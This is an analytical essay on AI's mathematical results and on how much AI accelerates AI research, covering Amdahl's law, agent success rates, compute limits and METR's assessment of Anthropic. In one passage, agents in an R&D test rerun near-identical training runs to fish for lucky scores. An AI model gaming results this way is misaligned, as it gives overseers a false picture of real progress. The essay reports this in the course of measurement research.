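The argument about new fields is stronger. Probability theory, calculus and group theory gave people the words for questions that nobody could have stated before. Some new fields didn't depend on earlier discoveries. Ord thinks someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody had those ideas for about two thousand years. If AGI needs an idea of this kind, many new searchers could help a lot, provided they could recognise the idea when they found it.

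Several mathematicians expect AI to have trouble recognising fruitful ideas. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Terence Tao*, recorded before the Navier–Stokes result, Tao says that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate, so the difficulty now is working out which ones are good. That can take a long time. Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted their positions less accurately until Kepler improved it. An idea's fruitfulness also depends on what other people later do with it. Tao therefore doubts that reinforcement learning can teach a model to recognise fruitful ideas in the way it teaches more localised skills.

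The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, of 3Blue1Brown, gives the example of group theory, the study of symmetry. Formulas exist for solving equations with powers up to the fourth, but in the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no such formula exists for the fifth power. Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion a few years later in a way that led to group theory. His contemporaries rejected his papers, partly because they were unclear and incomplete, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on the theory's current form. A training program that rewarded correct proofs would have given Abel's proof a higher reward than Galois's papers.

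In the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Grant Sanderson distinguished between building a bridge, which connects existing fields, and building a mountain, which creates a new one. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected elliptic curves with modular forms, but people had to develop both subjects over centuries before anyone could ask whether they were connected. Sanderson expected LLMs to be good at finding bridges because they cover every field. He considered building a new mountain a different skill, which AI had not yet shown, and would be surprised if a model that had it didn't also transform other kinds of work. He left open whether the Riemann hypothesis would require a bridge or a new mountain.

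Before the breakthroughs of 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that models had not really solved any problem that required creativity. But he saw a continuum between applying a known technique and inventing a new one, since a new technique may consist of a hundred known things put together in the right way. In his experience, inventing one mainly takes months of thinking about a problem, and he wasn't sure whether it takes anything else.

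Litt expected AI to do high-quality mathematics once it could do software tasks that take a person six months. It did so earlier, when the best models still often failed at software tasks that take a person about two working days. On Navier–Stokes, thousands of agents working at once with a reliable way to check results seem to have replaced the months of thought. This supports Litt's idea of a continuum, but it also suggests that many agents can replace long thought only where results can be checked reliably.

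### Patel's reply and the results since

Patel accepts Ord's description of the facts but draws the opposite conclusion. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions", so, Patel argues, we shouldn't assume that other great achievements require it. Patel adds that this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies want methods that work and don't need to understand why.

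Ord could agree with most of this. His essay appeared two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result and predicts only that mathematicians will still have deep work to do once AI has automated proof. AI did not pose the Navier–Stokes problem, so solving it is not evidence that AI can pose such problems. Patel's reply does show that a problem can be famous, important and unsolved for generations without requiring a new field. This does not establish whether the remaining problems of AI require one.

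The later results do not change the main point. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are all questions that people had asked long before. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is clearly a bridge in Sanderson's sense, and Alpöge's account suggests that the proof of the full hypothesis is one too, though a very long one. By early December 2026, no AI had founded a field or posed a question that mathematicians then took up as a major problem. That fits Benson-Tilsen's prediction that LLMs would not soon come up with many interesting mathematical concepts.

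However, Ord's essay also mentions, in a footnote, the work of finding powerful new methods and abstractions, and here AI's record has improved. People reused the ideas in the unit-distance construction within a week. An argument in one of OpenAI's October papers helped Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's chain of theta lifts gave Alpöge an idea he had not had in years of preparing for the problem. These are ideas about how to answer a question, and they go considerably beyond retrieving known proofs. They are smaller ideas than group theory or gradient descent, so Demski's prediction has probably come true in a modest form.

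Mathematicians may find more in the Riemann proof once they understand it. Alpöge expects massive simplifications. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to value this kind of work more, so that a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". If the right proof rests on a definition that the AI introduced and other mathematicians adopt, it would be the best evidence so far that AI can do conceptual research. If the proof simplifies to a clever arrangement of known results, that would strengthen Ord's position.

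Progress in mathematics also depends on the supply of good open problems. Tao has warned that AI is mining these "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison 2026). Ord similarly thinks that proving theorems within one field brings diminishing returns after a few decades, and that new fields make good problems plentiful again. If AI can't found new fields, it should eventually produce important mathematical results more slowly, which would be a visible sign of the limit Ord describes.

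### Direct uses of mathematics in AI research

Mathematical skill is useful to AI researchers, whatever AI's record implies about new concepts. In most of the examples so far, people did the mathematics.

In learning theory, the mathematical study of how and why training works, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Tensor Programs V* how to adjust the training settings as a network gets wider, so that the best settings for a small network also work well for a large one. Developers can then do their trial and error on the small network. The team tuned a network with 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for its GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took only 7% as much computation as one full training run. But theory of this kind is the exception. As Patel notes, deep learning has not needed much new theory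 over the past 15 years.

Better optimisers have mattered more. An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors a network makes into changes to its parameters. The Muon optimiser, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats each layer's changes as a matrix and evens them out so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Doing this exactly would be slow, but a short series of matrix multiplications approximates it well enough. The company Moonshot found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that Muon needed about half the compute of the standard optimiser to reach the same performance. If the efficiency of language models triples each year, a twofold gain equals seven to eight months of progress.

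The best-known example of AI finding faster algorithms is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. An LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the system keeps the best versions and varies them again. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. This has had hardly any practical effect. AlphaEvolve also made a more ordinary but more useful discovery, a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models. It made that part of training 23% faster and shortened training as a whole by 1%. Litt called AlphaEvolve "maybe some baby version" of the automated searches he hoped for in mathematics.

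Machine-checked proofs have mattered mainly for training, as with AlphaProof, which learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. They also let people trust results that nobody has read, as with the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. They have done much less for the rest of AI research. A researcher can prove that a program computes what it is supposed to, but has to train a model to find out whether a new training method makes it more capable, because that depends on how a particular network responds to particular data.

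## Working out which parts of AI research get faster

If AI takes an hour to write a program that used to take a month, the research project that needed the program gets about a month shorter, but the rest of the project takes as long as before. Somebody still has to think of something to try, decide whether it is worth trying, wait for a model to train and work out what the result means. To estimate the speed-up, we need to know how much of the project's time each step takes and how much AI shortens it.

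### From an idea to a result

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with and prioritising ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) divides it more finely, into six phases. Coming up with ideas is worth separating from choosing among them, because AI is much better at coming up with them.

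LLMs can suggest many ideas, and skill in mathematics helps with some kinds, such as new optimisers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. These ideas were for improving LLMs, though, and AI may be less able to come up with a new paradigm.

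Choosing among ideas takes research taste, and programming skill helps with this only indirectly, by making ideas easier to test. A proof checker can't determine which experiment deserves a month of computing time. AI has some of this ability. In an experiment that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But comparing two finished proposals is easier than finding a good one among thousands. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write. A large supply of ideas also makes choosing harder. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a growing backlog of untested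 hypotheses.

AI helps most with writing the code. In 2024, the researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* expected AI to take over engineering before idea generation. Agents have also become good at getting other people's code to work. On CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

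Running an experiment is partly human work, because somebody has to spread it over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in. AI is taking over much of this work, though the chips still need the same time to do the calculations. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

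The last step, interpreting the result, involves some statistics, which AI does well. The harder part is judging whether an improvement is real, and agents have been unreliable at this. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested all the steps together. They gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent method, unknown to either model, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

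Newer models also failed to match the human-made method, even though they had probably seen the paper describing it. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 went much better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week, but cost only $22 an hour. The projects differ in too many ways to explain the contrast with confidence. One possible reason is that Owen and Bye's agents had to improve on a method that people had already refined, which leaves fewer easy gains.

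### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a computer's work brings only a limited gain, because the other parts take as long as before. The same is true of research. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *m* times faster, that share takes *f*/*m* of the original total time, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. So:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*m*)

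If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.8 times. If it makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up is 3.6 times. Even if half of the work took no time, the speed-up would be only 2 times.

When AI speeds up several steps by different amounts, we calculate the new time for each step and add up the times. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary project that improves an existing method. We invented the shares and speed-ups, but they roughly fit the evidence above.

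| Step | Share of the time before | Speed-up | Time left, as a share of the original total | Share of the time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of an idea | 10% | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Choosing among ideas | 10% | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Writing the code | 40% | 10 | 4% | 8% |
| Running the experiment | 30% | 1.2 | 25% | 51% |
| Interpreting the result | 10% | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Whole project | 100% | 2.0 | 49% | 100% |

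Coding used to be the longest step and is now the shortest. If AI wrote the code a hundred times faster instead of ten, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2. Making people twice as fast at choosing ideas would help slightly more. The Decoder describes a real shift of this kind at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

Researchers on a conceptual project probably divide their time very differently. Suppose thinking of the idea takes 60% of the time, choosing 20%, coding 5%, running 10% and interpreting 5%. With the same speed-ups for each step, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. If AI doesn't help with finding the idea, the speed-up falls to 1.1, compared with 1.9 for the project in the table. We can therefore use AI's skill at programming to predict quite a lot about how fast existing methods will improve, but very little about how soon someone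 will find a new paradigm.

The law also shows why it matters whether AI becomes more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. Greater efficiency yields more AI research work per unit of compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the earlier example, 80% of the work goes ten times faster, which gives an overall speed-up of 3.6. If AI becomes twice as fast at that work, the overall speed-up rises to 4.2. If AI instead becomes able to do half of the remaining 20% at the original tenfold speed, it rises to 5.3.

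### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

The most detailed public figures on how well AI does at different research tasks come from OpenAI. The company uses an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the results in November with a revised method.

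According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between the start of August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

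The figure for serving code is low even though programming is one of the things LLMs do best. Such code has to fit into a large system that engineers have already tuned for speed, so a program that merely works may not be good enough. In its summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives a failure rate of 75% for this kind of task. That probably overstates the problem, because it would include tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in.

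OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, not only improvements in the models. The figures also cover only tasks that someone chose to give an agent, so they leave out ideas that researchers worked out on their own.

We can roughly convert an agent's success rate into a speed-up. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a success rate of 46%, the average task takes just under two hours of the researcher's time, a speed-up of 1.5. At 79% the speed-up is 3.1, and at 25% it is 1.2. If explaining and checking took an hour instead, the speed-up at 46% would be only 1.15, and at 25% the agent would slow the researcher down.

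This is somewhat pessimistic, because an agent that gets stuck may need only a hint. In the first half of 2026, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Still, a realistic value of *m* for a whole category of research work in late 2026 may be closer to 2 or 3 than to 10.

### Compute as a limit on experiments

In the imaginary project, running the experiment ended up taking half of the time. AI can't shorten this step much unless the experiment needs less compute or the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ways compute can limit research. Researchers need it for experiments, for the final training of a new model, and for the agents that do research. A company that runs more agents may therefore have fewer chips left for the experiments those agents design.

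In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000 a day.

Researchers seem to have more experiments waiting than their chips can handle. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute assigned to certain Astra training experiments fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses for it ready, though we can't tell from the post how valuable they were. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record the same month, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so we don't know how much of the increase came from agents.

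For a few years, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the top developers together probably used less than half.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers can save compute by thinking harder. They can choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or make the code run faster on the same chips. But however carefully they think through an idea for improving large models, they eventually have to test it on a large model.

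Economists express the balance between these two points as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more labour per unit of compute. With compute *K* and labour *L* both set to 1 at today's level, and *γ* as the weight of compute, the usual formula is:

research effort = (*γ* × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

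When σ is 1, this becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*). The next table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and compute doesn't. It gives compute a weight of two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess about its share of spending.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace compute) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
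| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which labour takes a third of the time. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up the project, but when it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The value of σ therefore matters a great deal if AI supplies the equivalent of millions of researchers.

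In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

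In a second model, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ this time was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

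The same 27 yearly observations thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether an experiment has to grow with the model it is meant to improve. Both estimates have problems. If the first model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly. The second estimate depends on a guess about research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, so the data can't show how companies behave when that number changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

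The weight of compute is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives labour a weight of 0.7, because about 70% of American research and development spending goes on labour. With that weight and a σ of 1, ten times as much labour would raise research effort fivefold, rather than the 2.2-fold in the table. But AI research uses much more compute than most other fields. A survey in OpenAI's November post allows a rough check. To keep the agents, the median researcher would have given up either 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If the two losses are equally bad and σ is 1, compute has a weight of about 0.59, fairly close to two-thirds.

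For work on the largest models, I assume a σ between 0.5 and 1. Companies clearly can save some compute by using more labour, but they have never done without large experiments. With σ in that range, ten times as much labour would raise research effort by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

### Experiments that need little compute

The limit may be looser for conceptual research, because a new idea about learning can often show its first effects in a small network. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second model. If experiments at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. They treat this ratio as fixed, but AI could raise it by getting better at predicting which small results will hold at full size.

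Some experiments are very cheap for a large company. Anthropic's nine agents used $18,000, which is about what the company spent on compute and infrastructure every 15 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. If Byrnes is right that the next paradigm needs a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022, the need for compute would hardly delay its discovery.

Small experiments can also mislead, as they might have done with the transformer. An improvement that works on its own may conflict with a dozen others already built into a large model. So a shortage of compute probably delays proving that a new paradigm works more than it delays discovering it. It could still delay the discovery if researchers can only recognise the right idea at a large scale.

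### The objection that companies could already hire programmers

One might argue that cheap programming from AI can't make much difference to AI research, because AI companies are rich and would have hired more programmers if a shortage were holding them back. People who make this argument usually think that progress depends on picking the right idea and having enough chips to test it.

But when a company stops hiring programmers, that shows only that another one isn't worth the full cost at present, including salary and the time colleagues spend on training and coordination. A thousand more might still be useful at a hundredth of the price. With labour that cheap, a team could check every surprising result with a second, independently written program, or have someone watch every training run through the night. It could also rewrite the code for a minor experiment to use half as many chips,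 which would not have been worth a week of an engineer's time before. Some of these uses save compute, so they help even if chips are the main constraint.

Speed matters as well, and hiring more programmers doesn't increase it much. Suppose an experiment takes a week to program and a week to run, and each experiment depends on the result of the last. A series of 26 then takes a year. Ten times as many programmers could work on ten such series at once, if there were enough chips, but each series would still take about a year. A programmer who works ten times as fast would finish one in 29 weeks. In conceptual research, where one idea often has to come before the next, faster programmers could help more than additional ones.

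Agents are also available immediately and in any number. A researcher can start 20 of them in the afternoon and stop them in the evening, which nobody can do with employees. The supply of people who can do this work well is limited, so even a rich company can't hire as many as it wants.

The answers to OpenAI's survey are some evidence that agents provide something hiring did not. If agents were only a substitute for programmers the company had chosen not to hire, it would be odd to give up 40% of a team to keep the agents. But the choice was hypothetical and covered only three months, and a team that lost people with good ideas might not notice the damage in that time.

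The objection is more convincing when ideas are the scarce input. Companies could have paid hundreds of people to look for alternatives to LLMs, but mostly preferred to spend the money on LLMs. Cheaper programming doesn't change that preference. It may help outsiders more, because a researcher with an unusual learning algorithm and no engineers can now get it built and tested on a small scale for a few thousand dollars.

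## Measuring the speed-up so far

We estimated from an imaginary project, with invented shares, that AI makes work on existing methods about twice as fast. We can check that figure against real companies by asking researchers how much AI helps them, counting the code they produce, running trials in which people do some tasks without AI, or comparing how fast successive models improve. The results range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because these checks measure different things.

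### Trials and surveys

In early 2025 METR ran a controlled trial with 16 open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the result to their inexperience with such tools. METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but according to Kwa, developers by then preferred working with AI so strongly that a trial could no longer measure the speed-up. A developer who refuses to do a task without AI probably expects AI to help a lot with it, so a trial that loses those tasks will underestimate the benefit.

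The gap between belief and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence is self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. Using AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week is a huge gain in speed, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. At the median, respondents reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the value question was worded.

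Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who find AI useful may have been more likely to do so. METR examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

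Surveys inside Anthropic have produced larger numbers. The median answer in March 2026 was a fourfold increase in output. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls and said that, on average, the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had criticised an earlier survey for its small sample, for answer options that were too coarse, and for counting one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not agree that the survey showed this.

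Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes asking only employees who clearly understand the different meanings of "productivity gain", ideally through an outside organisation. METR suggests also asking managers about their teams. Both changes would help, but managers, like employees, can't observe how their teams would have performed without AI.

### The volume of code

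Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa calculated that the eightfold increase would multiply a researcher's total output by about 2.8 (8^0.5). This uses the simplest economic model and assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old.

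The rise in total output hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and writing. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only by coding at least 23 times as fast. That frees a lot of time for other work, and total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so coding about four times as fast is enough to produce eight times as much code, and total output rises about 3.1-fold.

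The assumption about quality is weaker. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, and AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, the gain in output falls to a factor of about 2. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. And code that passes tests may not be good enough to use. In a study in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

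Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents raised a researcher's output about 2.5-fold, though other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Research also needs compute, and Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research grows with labour to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, a 2.5-fold increase in labour would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

### How the capability index works

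The most direct measure would be how fast a company's models improve. A single benchmark can't measure this for long, because early models fail at nearly all of its tasks and later ones solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, which also includes internal benchmarks.

The method, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, comes from school testing and goes by the name of item response theory. Each model gets an ability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a steepness, *s*, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. In the usual version:

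expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares some benchmarks with each.

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 88% and one 20 points above scores 98%. Near the top of a benchmark, a large difference in ability makes only a small difference in the score, which a few faulty questions could hide. This problem is growing, since Anthropic's best models already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

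Another weakness of the scale for detecting acceleration is that a point of ability, unlike a metre or a second, has no natural size. If different assumptions about task difficulty stretch the upper part of the scale, progress that looked steady will appear to accelerate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try out the unreleased models.

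Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speed-up were closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

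When METR included all developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case the company improved less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

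The rise could also partly be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in spring 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the public models alone one could argue that progress jumped and then continued at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump and a change of slope. The slope after the jump was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, so allowing for a jump makes the acceleration somewhat smaller but doesn't remove it.

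METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause. Any gain from hiring belongs in the allowance for a larger research effort, so also counting it as a speed-up from AI would count it twice.

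Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), though it accepts free use of their models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work.

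Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. METR did not collect its own data, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

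METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the index contains almost nothing else. Benchmark builders have to state each task exactly and decide how to score the answer. Epoch AI similarly warns that an earlier acceleration, which coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, may have been smaller on tasks whose results are hard to check.

### From faster progress to faster research

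AI models can improve through more training compute or better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three.

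The remaining work in our sum is research, so we need the speed-up for algorithms. To convert METR's figures in the table, we assume that AI causes 80% of the acceleration (so we raise the overall figure to the power of 0.8) and that algorithms used to contribute half of the progress.

| Overall pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic research due to AI |
|---|---|---|
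| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (index with all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 (METR's conclusion) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed-up of labour must be the square of the speed-up of algorithmic research, so between 4 and 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside.

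Cotra's 10 is close to the 12 from the Slack polls but far above Kwa's 2.5. Kwa's figure is for the spring, before the most recent models, and leaves out help with work other than coding. These differences may not fully explain the fourfold gap. If researchers work only three or four times as fast, either they need less extra labour than Cotra's model implies, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The removed evidence might settle this. Without it, Cotra's 10 is too uncertain to use as a measurement, particularly since it adds three assumptions to the same estimate of a doubling.

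### Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's steady trend

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out. It introduced its method in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, chat messages and other documents, and grouped them by type. Claude then investigated how people and AI do each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than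 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

A model may overrate its own contribution, though the same bias in February would have affected that figure too. The 26% is also a share of work, not a speed-up. If AI did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, so the speed-up depends heavily on how much AI helps with the other tasks. Suppose the 26% goes five times as fast, another 65% goes one and a half times as fast, and the last 9% doesn't change. Research then goes 1.7 times as fast, so the 26% is consistent with a modest speed-up. For researchers to work four times as fast, the low end of Cotra's range, the 65% would have to go nearly five times as fast even if the AI-led part went ten times as fast. That is a lot to expect of tasks in which people still do much of the work.

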